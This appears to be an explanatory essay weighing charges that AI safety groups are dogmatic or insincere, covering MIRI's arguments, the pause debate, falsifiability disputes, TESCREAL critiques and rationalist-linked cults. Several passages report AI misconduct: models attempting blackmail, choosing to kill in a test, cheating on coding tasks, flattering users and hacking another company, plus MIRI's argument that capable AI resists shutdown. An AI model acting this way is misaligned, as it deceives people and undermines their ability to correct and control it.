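# Are AI safety organisations dogmatic, and do they act on what they say they believe?

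## What are AI safety organisations accused of, and which organisations are meant?

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, which many people in the field think could include human extinction. Critics make two main accusations against its organisations. Some say they behave like a dogmatic movement, certain of their beliefs and unwilling to listen to outsiders. Others say they do not act as if their own warnings were true, and point above all to companies that keep building AI even though their leaders say it could kill everyone.

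The organisations critics have in mind differ a good deal, and a complaint that fits a research charity may not apply to a company at all.

### The groups

The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members want to reason better, using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many think advanced AI is the greatest danger people face. The community has no membership list, and some members share houses around San Francisco while others have only read the blogs. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten is among the best known of these blogs.

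The effective altruism (EA) movement took its name in 2011. Its followers use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and they give to global health and farm animal welfare as well as to work on threats to humanity's survival. Many people belong to both the EA and rationalist movements, though some rationalists would not call themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. EA matters to this dispute mostly because it supplies AI safety organisations with money and recruits.

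The nonprofits include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to speed up AI. He came to doubt that this was safe, and from 2005 the institute worked on the risks instead. It took its current name in 2013 and now asks for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy, and PauseAI campaigns publicly for a halt. Much of the nonprofits' money comes from a few large donors. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

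Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are not ordinary charities, but effective altruists provided some of the early money and staff for OpenAI and Anthropic, and these ties still matter for hiring. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, Samin complains that OpenAI once drew talented people with its nonprofit structure and that Anthropic now draws effective altruists and rationalists by saying the right things in public.

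### Why they expect a catastrophe

MIRI's *The Problem*, published on its website in 2025, gives the starkest version of the argument. It starts from the claim that nothing limits AI to human-level ability. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can add computing power to an AI but can't enlarge a human brain. AI that is good at AI research could also speed up the development of its successors.

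The next step in the argument is that a system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep working towards a result and find ways around obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about winning but still changes its plan each time an opponent blocks it. Being switched off or having its goals rewritten would stop a system from achieving almost any result, so a capable enough system would tend to prevent both, even without a survival instinct.

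Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, and MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near able to do it. Engineers make a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line. They cannot tell by inspecting the network what goals, if any, training has given it. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue from that of getting any chosen goal into the system, and considers the second more basic. It compares training with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them a taste for sugar that led them to invent junk food. MIRI argues that a system far more capable than people, pursuing a goal slightly different from the intended one, would use the land and energy that people live on, without malice, much as builders clear crabgrass from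 a construction site.

Each of these steps has opponents. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and must still learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that his own argument only requires this trend to pass the human level at some point. This is a fair reply on whether machines can overtake people, but it doesn't address Pinker's other point, about how much power over the world the extra intelligence would bring.

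People in these circles often express their fear as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The expression began as rationalist shorthand and spread in 2023. MIRI's research leadership estimates it at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in soon. The document giving that estimate also includes older ones from two other researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, once offered 10% over twenty years and in April 2024 said he actually thought it was more than 50%. Jan Leike, while leading alignment work at OpenAI in 2023, gave a range from 10% to 90%. They were all answering different questions, over different periods and with different assumptions about what governments do, so comparing their numbers directly is risky. Even the lowest estimate seems high enough that anyone taking the risk on other people's behalf should explain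 why.

### From 2012 to 2026

Both complaints are older than the companies they now mostly concern. GiveWell (2010) held that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but also that the Singularity Institute was not a strong place to donate. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, gave his reasons at length in a post on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read them.

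Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to the institute's plan to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI and then build one or help others to. First, he thought an all-powerful AI would turn out disastrously more than nine times in ten, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof that its goals were safe, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Second, he thought the institute had ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car, and Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work the same way by default. Third, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions all being true, so its theory would probably be irrelevant to the AI people actually built.

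Of these objections, "tools by default" was a poor forecast, because the companies have gone on to build agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* lists the hacking of another company by OpenAI's agents among the incidents of 2026. The worry about irrelevance seems to have held up better, since today's systems come out of training, and MIRI itself now stresses that developers grow them rather than design them.

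The rest of the post was about the institute as an organisation and contains early versions of both complaints. Karnofsky thought the institute believed in its own superior rationality but had few achievements to support that belief. He wrote that when others rejected its arguments, it tended to conclude that they reasoned less well instead of improving the arguments. He also saw an "overall disconnect" between its goals and activities. The institute said that the fate of the world depended on a theory of Friendly AI, but its core staff seemed to spend their time on blog posts and rationality training. A 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him.

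Yet Karnofsky credited many of the people involved with a sincere wish to help the world. The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that the institute had never answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour, and it is evidence that the institute was not simply dogmatic in 2012. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had attributed his disagreement with MIRI's supporters mainly to "Pascal's Mugging", the puzzle of whether a minute chance of an immense payoff should govern a decision. Most of the supporters he met had argued that way, though he had noted in 2012 that the institute's most prominent figures did not.

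The complaint about conduct became much more serious once the people giving the warning were running the companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and two other Turing Award winners also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. Critics have cited this Statement on AI Risk ever since, and have sometimes read too much into it. The signatories gave no probability and made no commitments, and a person can think a danger deserves priority while thinking it unlikely. The statement does show, however, that the three executives had considered the risk.

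In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but President Trump refused because he feared losing ground to China. Homeland Security News Wire asked in its headline whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both fighting for market dominance ahead of planned stock-market listings. In *The Curve Bends You*, a report on a conference that autumn, Zvi Mowshowitz described laboratory staff as "freaking out". The causes he listed included the hacking incident and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had issued a public warning when he left Anthropic. By early November people were arguing about whether a safety-minded company must stop even if its rivals do not. Alexander, arguing against this demand, named it SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness").

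### The two charges, step by step

The charge of dogmatism, put as strongly as its premises allow, runs like this:

1. People who want the truth treat informed disagreement as possible evidence that they are wrong.
2. The groups that warn of AI catastrophe put such disagreement down to the failings of whoever disagrees.
3. Inside these groups, friendships, jobs and grants come more easily to people who accept the central claims.
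4. A belief that survives on those terms is a dogma, and outsiders should not take the believers' confidence as evidence of danger.

Karnofsky's post supports the claim about disagreement for one small institute in 2012, though Muehlhauser's answer counts somewhat against it. Whether the claim holds for a whole field today is a question of fact. The argument also doesn't show that AI is safe, since dogmatists are sometimes right.

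The charge about conduct has a different shape:

1. The leaders of the frontier developers say that AI might kill everyone.
2. Anyone who believes this of their own work should stop, unless they have an extraordinarily good reason to go on.
3. The companies keep building more capable AI, and none has given up the work on its own.
4. The reason they usually offer, that a less careful developer would take their place, is not good enough.
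5. So they do not act as if what they say were true.

The case for carrying on depends mostly on that reason, the replacement argument. MIRI accepts part of it, agreeing that a cautious project that halts "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead". But MIRI also thinks that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone no matter who built it. If so, having a careful developer in the lead doesn't help, and a person can accept that stopping alone achieves little and still see no good in carrying on.

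Critics who accept the argument draw three different conclusions from it, and often confuse them. Some conclude that the companies do not believe their own warnings. After the 2023 statement, several commentators suspected publicity, or an attempt to shape regulation in the signatories' favour. Showing that the companies are insincere requires evidence of what people think, such as what they say in private or what they give up, because someone who sincerely believed the replacement argument would also keep building.

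Others conclude that the builders believe the warnings but reason badly. Zvi thinks the companies' plan appears to be to get today's AI to solve alignment for its successors, and calls this "no plan". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi passes on the writer Ruxandra Teslo's remark that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them and feel that they cannot stop by themselves. This may be another example of bad reasoning, but the remark is second-hand and could describe either weakness of will or a correct view that nobody can leave the race on their own.

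The remaining conclusion is that the builders are sincere, and may even have done their calculations properly, but are acting immorally. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, heads part of his reply with the claim that building something that might kill everyone is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself whatever good the builder hopes to do. Proof of sincerity would not help the accused and, if anything, would make matters worse, since they could no longer plead ignorance.

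### Who is complaining

Outside critics, such as Pinker, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, mostly think the fear itself is mistaken. Gebru and Torres trace it to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Insiders share the fear and want people to act on it. MIRI quotes the warnings of well-known researchers as grounds for stopping, as does PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, whereas a sceptic would quote them as hype. Geoffrey Irving (2026) takes a milder position in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defending a pause that one company begins alone and ends if nobody follows. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a past donor to MIRI, calls Alexander one of his heroes but opposes him. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, imagines someone who learns that the people building AI sincerely think a catastrophe is possible and are going "full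 speed ahead" regardless, and who naturally wonders whether this is "some kind of death cult".

The same remedy would not satisfy both camps. If the companies stopped talking about extinction but kept building AI, many outside critics would have one less complaint, while the insiders would be horrified.

"Death cult" also shows a tension between the charges, because critics of dogma say that these people believe too firmly, while critics of conduct often say that they don't really believe. To some extent the charges apply to different people. MIRI is an obvious target for the charge of dogma, but critics can hardly accuse it of ignoring its own conclusion, because it calls for a halt as loudly as it can. The charges do conflict when critics make both against the companies, or against the people who move between them and the rationalist scene.

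The same person can hold a belief dogmatically and fail to act on it, because a belief can mark someone as a member of a group without guiding what they do. A churchgoer may affirm every Sunday that wealth endangers the soul and spend the week trying to get a raise. If a p(doom) of 20% works this way among AI researchers, stating it is easy and shows that they have thought about the subject, while disputing it might lose them some friends. They would then hold on to the belief stubbornly and carry on with their work as before.

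Vitalik thinks the plan that Alexander defends, in which careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety, rests on the belief that "we are the good guys". If that is the dogma, it gives those who hold it a reason to build faster. Choices that require a sacrifice help to show whether people act on their beliefs or state them only to signal which group they belong to. If p(doom) is only such a signal, people with high and low estimates should take the same jobs and keep the same shares.

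## Why do critics call the movement dogmatic?

Being wrong does not make a movement dogmatic, and neither does being confident. The charge concerns how people hold a belief and how they treat anyone who questions it. An outsider can check for four marks:

- Members protect their claims from counter-evidence. They cannot name an observation that would lower their confidence, or they explain away each unwelcome one after it arrives.
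- Members defer to founders, accepting a claim because of who made it and seldom asking how that person's earlier claims turned out.
- Dissent has a price, in friendships, jobs or grants.
- One cause overrides all others, so that every other problem seems trivial beside it.

Critics' best-known arguments are mostly about how the movement treats counter-evidence and how it puts one cause above all others. Critics say less about whether the movement penalises dissent, which takes surveys and fieldwork to establish.

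### Could any evidence count against the warnings?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for AI catastrophe is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it. They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, an AI company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy. AI safety has no text that everyone in the field accepts, so they criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

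Yudkowsky and Soares repeat MIRI's argument that today's training methods will give an AI goals nobody intended, and they rely mainly on the same comparison with evolution. They think that what an AI will want when it has more power is as hard to predict as the peacock's tail would have been. Barnett and colleagues object that this is a claim about existing training methods, so there should be evidence for it in existing models. In the chapter that makes the case, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two fictional aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, and practically no research. They say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it also predicts something about weaker systems, though they don't ask for a real hostile superintelligence as proof.

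The book's online appendix does list real cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail, several models chose to kill a person in a scenario Anthropic invented, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT began to flatter its users after an update, and some people who talked to chatbots became delusional. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory of "alien drives" predicts all this. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are rare and, like Hitler's own, thoroughly human.

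In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage rebuttal on LessWrong, S.K. cites behaviour that is harder to call human. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, because aligning an AI that had them might be no easier than stopping the Germans from becoming Nazis.

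Barnett and colleagues say that the listed cases are evidence against alien drives. They also say that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If such observations can count against the theory, it isn't unfalsifiable, which partly undermines their own title. Their remaining complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares reason. They say the two men did not foresee language models, did not expect such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these things all along. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by dogmatism, and critics can test it by comparing what the two men wrote beforehand with what happened.

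Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI's friendliness should count very little in its favour, because developers trained the model over and over until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should think without specific evidence. Their comparison leaves out the training. If an employer had dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence that the remaining staff were generous, but that would still fall far short of showing that anyone planned to poison the office.

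S.K. makes the related point that current models would gain nothing by plotting, because none could survive without people or take over the world. If so, both sides should expect current models to behave well, and this good behaviour can't do much to show which side is right.

### Predictions about the present

A theory about a future event can still have consequences that people can check before the event. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be in the sky next month, and a climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 will also have one for 2040. Yudkowsky has answered the demand for such earlier predictions by arguing that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than its course. A chess player can be sure that Stockfish will win without being able to guess its moves. But this confidence comes from the many games in which Stockfish has beaten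 people, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligent AI.

The theory's most obvious prediction about the present is that training will reward a stand-in for what developers want, and that models will pursue the stand-in. S.K. gives the example of flattery, which training encouraged because users liked it, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it. The prediction has held up well, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to the essay by Barnett and colleagues, pointed out that it is not distinctive. A 1998 paper described a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres out. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to shuffle back and forth along one straight stretch. If specialists already knew about the problem,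 Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve little credit for predicting it, but the old examples also show that this part of the theory describes a real problem.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has argued with Barnett about what falsifiability means. He thinks it is a relation between two theories, which are testable against each other only when they predict different things. The pessimists made plenty of falsifiable predictions that set them apart from people who thought human-level AI was very far off or would remain a passive tool. They differ much less from someone like Barnett, who also expects very powerful AI but thinks it will probably turn out well. The two views may predict much the same events until it is too late to act on the difference, in which case the optimism is no easier to test than the pessimism.

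This seems logically right, and it makes "unfalsifiable" a much weaker criticism. But it creates a problem for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at "upward of 90%", as MIRI's research leaders do. If two theories predict the same observations, those observations can't make one much more likely than the other. The confidence has to come from the theoretical argument, and a reader who finds that argument only moderately persuasive has no reason to be that confident.

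*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted by a LessWrong reader, makes an earlier version of the charge. It argues that the literature lists possible routes to extinction, so whenever someone blocks one route, another takes its place. A list of routes isn't suspicious in itself. If someone gives five independent routes a 10% chance each, the total risk is about 41%, and ruling out one route should lower it to about 34%. The person is being dogmatic if their total stays at 41% however many routes other people close, which a critic can check by asking for their estimate before and after a route is closed.

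### Evolution, learning and trial and error

The rest of the essay argues against the theory itself. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds little of what a brain comes to store and nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues therefore think gradient descent resembles learning more than evolution, and people tend to absorb what their upbringing teaches them. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

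A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that engineers do not control each connection in any useful sense. They choose a simple measure of success and a simple rule for updating the network, and both "would easily fit into DNA". S.K. doubts the claim about upbringing and mentions extramarital sex, which many societies have condemned without getting their members to give it up.

Barnett and colleagues also defend trial and error, which made cars and planes safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will fail for superintelligence, because engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues don't expect such a sharp break between weak and dangerous systems. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, yet it cannot take over the world. They expect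 AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which developers can notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

S.K.'s answer relies on the story in *AI 2027*, in which an AI becomes misaligned and nobody notices because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. Barnett and colleagues were complaining about this use of stories as support. But the story does identify a condition that their optimism depends on, that developers notice errors while they can still do something about them. In 2026, after the essay came out, OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Either side could cite this as evidence, because the agents did harm that OpenAI had not intended, but people found out and could respond.

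These disagreements, including the one about gradient descent, are ordinary technical ones, and an outsider can follow the reasons on both sides. That counts against the claim that believers treat their views as beyond argument.

Some readers on the forum distrusted the essay because of Mechanize's business. Barnett answered that he had been arguing against pausing AI since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He had also made the same complaint about MIRI before Mechanize existed. Another commenter raised a similar suspicion about Yudkowsky, putting his salary at MIRI at $600,000 a year. Both accusations risk the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its source instead of examining the reasons for it. A writer's financial interest is a good reason to check quotations and look for missing evidence. It matters most when readers have to take the writer's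 word, but here they can mostly read the book and the essay for themselves.

### The likeness to religion

Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science" because, in their view, Yudkowsky and Soares build elaborate theories about immensely powerful beings that do not exist, rely on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and conclude that the only possible outcomes for humanity are successful alignment and extinction. Barnett and colleagues would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because flat-earthers at least start from something they have observed.

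Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful version of the comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), before today's chatbots existed. He compared popular books by Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found a world divided between good and bad, people who feel alienated from it, and the hope of a coming transformation that will give them a new world and purified bodies. In the modern version, people escape death by copying their minds into machines. The writers he studied mostly looked forward to this transformation, so his comparison fits the hopes of the early movement better than MIRI's present campaign for a halt.

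In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski likened the fear of AI to a religion whose followers expect to build their god instead of finding one already there. He challenged some of the arguments directly, observing for instance that Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him much to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. But he also put a lot of weight on standing back to look at the people making the arguments. He said that if people in strange robes invite a visitor to join their remote compound, the visitor should leave, even if every one of their arguments seems irrefutable.

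In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, extended the criticism to technology billionaires and the thinkers whose ideas they like. He describes a faith in salvation by technology that treats every problem as an engineering problem, gives companies a reason to grow without end and promises to overcome all limits, even death. In much of the book, he examines whether the promises are physically realistic, for example whether large numbers of people could live on Mars. That part of his criticism does not depend on the comparison with religion.

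The comparison with religion is weaker evidence against the movement's beliefs than critics sometimes suggest. Any warning that humanity may soon die out will sound apocalyptic, whether or not it is true. A warning about nuclear war in October 1962 would have sounded apocalyptic too, and it would have been sensible. The form of a belief doesn't show whether it is right, so treating a resemblance to religion as a refutation is a version of the genetic fallacy.

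The long history of failed doomsday predictions is better evidence, since it gives people a reason to start with a low probability and to require strong evidence before raising it. Even this record is somewhat misleading, because people could only have compiled it in a world that had not ended. Critics can make better use of the comparison by checking whether forecasters of AI catastrophe move the date or reinterpret the prediction when it fails, as followers of failed prophecies often do.

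### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres try to explain where the beliefs came from. They published their full case in 2024 in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper in the journal *First Monday*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and the extropians were an especially optimistic branch of them. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. Longtermists believe that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks, because so many people may live then.

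Some of the evidence for a shared lineage is about the people involved. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both on the extropians' email list in the 1990s. Bostrom also helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, his writings on the value of the far future influenced longtermism, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to a wide audience. The rest of the evidence is about shared ideas, above all the importance that these groups attach to IQ and to intelligence in general, which Gebru and Torres trace back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century.

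The personal connections seem solid, but people disagree about what follows from them. Writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, from the left of the transhumanist movement, called the thesis a conspiracy theory that combines contradictory ideas. The label also covers people who want very different things from AI. Critics have applied it both to Marc Andreessen, an investor who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths and amount to murder, and to Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

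Gebru and Torres answer that both camps picture AI as the source of either paradise or apocalypse, and so treat it as the most important thing in the world. The quarrel between the camps does not refute this, since Catholics and Protestants also share an origin and many beliefs, and have fought wars against each other. But it does limit what the label "TESCREAList" can explain, because knowing that the label fits someone does not help anyone predict whether that person will build advanced AI or campaign for a ban.

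A shameful origin is also weak evidence that a belief is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, gave it the formula that researchers still use, including those who measure racial discrimination. An idea's history matters more when people hold it mainly because their teachers did, since showing that the teachers were unreliable then removes most of their reason to believe it. This might weaken the case of a young effective altruist who fears AI mainly because respected friends do, but it does little to weaken Hinton's, because he came to his fear after a career spent on neural networks.

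Gebru and Torres also make an argument about AI that does not depend on Huxley, and MIRI could agree with nearly all of it. They accuse the movement of justifying "attempts to build unscoped systems which are inherently unsafe". They mean that engineers cannot properly test a product that is supposed to do everything, as they can one designed for a definite job.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) builds on the claim about eugenics and tries to measure what AI safety leaves out. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Silva also quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said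 of the dangers that technology already poses to the public that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Tegmark's remark is a clear example of one cause overriding the others. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because Silva put each paper into only one category. Ethics papers were defined as those about harms such as discrimination, and safety papers as those about misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about racism in an AI system would usually be counted as ethics, whatever its author thought about extinction. Researchers also specialise, and a cancer specialist would not be called dogmatic for not studying malaria. Effective altruists still give to global health and farm animal causes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only AI matters to them.

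### Founders and cults

Some of the sharpest criticism of deference to founders comes from inside the community. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues reached the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter responded to its demand for empirical evidence by saying that Yudkowsky had anticipated such demands in the Sequences, his long early series of essays on reasoning. The commenter included a link but at first gave no further argument. Another commenter said that some circles see Yudkowsky as something of a prophet. But others in the same discussion attacked his manners, technical knowledge and record at length.

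*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the same forum, drew attention to the weak points in that record because newcomers in particular tended not to know about them. Its author's impression was that Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career had followed from "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology. But the author had used the first examples that came to mind and was unsure they could defend the general claim. So the post can't show how good a forecaster Yudkowsky is overall, but it does suggest that some people were trusting him without checking and that others felt free to say so publicly.

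Yudkowsky joined the forum discussion and pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he realised that alignment might need work, and told the institute's main financial supporter, who had been paying for an all-out attempt to build AI. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on alignment would not finish in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. These were large changes, and the first could have cost him his funding. But both moved him towards greater alarm, and critics doubt whether any evidence could move him the other way.

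Yudkowsky had also thought about the danger of fanaticism long before most of these critics wrote. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, an essay from 2007, he argued that ordinary human nature is enough to make a group cultish, even without a bad founder or a hidden flaw, because people readily divide the world into insiders and outsiders, and enthusiasm for a good idea feeds on itself. He specifically denied that devotion to rationality would protect anyone. He compared resisting the tendency to keeping a house cooler than the air outside, which requires running the air conditioner constantly. On this view, it's better to ask how cultish a group is, in which respects, and what its members are doing to resist the tendency than to ask whether it is a cult.

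The essay is evidence against critics who think nobody in the movement has considered the problem. It does not show that the movement is safe from the problem, because it argues that a group that has read about cults can still become one. Several small groups on the edges of the rationalist community later became cults, including the Zizians, whose members prosecutors have linked to several killings.

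## Why did abusive groups form among rationalists, and what do they show?

Perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have grown up among rationalists, according to Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, August 2025). Some seem to have harmed nobody, but others left their members traumatised, and investigators have linked the most notorious group, the Zizians, to six deaths. The groups had less in common than the word "cult" suggests, and the evidence about some is much better than about others, although critics sometimes cite them as proof of what the whole movement is really like.

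### Four groups

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 as an independent research organisation that also helped to run early effective altruist conferences. Its researchers tried to build a complete theory of psychology, which they called Connection Theory, and practised it on one another. In "belief reporting", a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Some researchers came to think that mental processes could jump between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult had real power. Rival factions eventually fought each other with rituals. Zoe Curzi, a former member, described lasting psychological harm in a 2021 essay. But some of Leverage's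 teams stayed fairly normal to the end, and former insiders told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer.

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its members borrowed much of their outlook from a role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*. Dill supposedly understood this outlook best, which gave him a lot of control over the others. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and everyone else. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist. One interviewee mentioned sexual boundary violations and coerced drug-taking, but thought the cynicism had done even more damage because it took so long to trust anyone again. These are accusations from people who knew the camp. Another member, who had spent years in a dead-end job, remembered that Dill put him in charge of a dozen people and that he turned out to be good at it.

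Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, until 2012. Claims about the loose circle of friends and admirers around him are harder to establish. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote on LessWrong in 2021 about a psychotic episode she had in 2017. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that Vassar's circle urged people to break with conventional thinking, sometimes with the help of psychedelic drugs, and he linked the circle to psychotic episodes like hers. Taylor disagreed and put more weight on conditions at MIRI, including secrecy about research and talk of imminent catastrophe. Her account is good evidence that the episode happened, but the claim that Vassar's circle caused it is an allegation that she disputes.

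The Zizians gathered around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who had moved to the San Francisco area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Outsiders coined the name, and the people it refers to deny being a group with a leader. They combined veganism and anarchism with a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. LaSota attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, but came to regard CFAR and MIRI as corrupt. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against a CFAR event.

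Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, describes six deaths since 2022, including those of two associates of the group. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot and killed Emma Borhanian during what he said was an attack on him by several people, who stabbed him about fifty times. On New Year's Eve someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, whose daughter Michelle had become involved with the group that year, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont, where agents also killed Ophelia Bauckholt, a passenger in the car.

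### The criminal cases

Seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states in February 2026, and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. In June prosecutors brought the most serious charges yet against Michelle Zajko, accusing her of murdering her parents. She denies it and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. The district attorney conceded that he had no "smoking gun" but said that shell casings from her parents' house matched others police found in her backyard in Vermont, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*.

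Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car in Vermont, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In late September, the court held the first hearing in her case for more than a year, and the judge set the next for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Her lawyers dispute the official account of the stop, saying in a court filing that agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid when they decided to remove the pair from the car by force (NEPM, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). In California, prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Lind, and two people accused of attacking Lind in 2022 are due to stand trial in January 2027.

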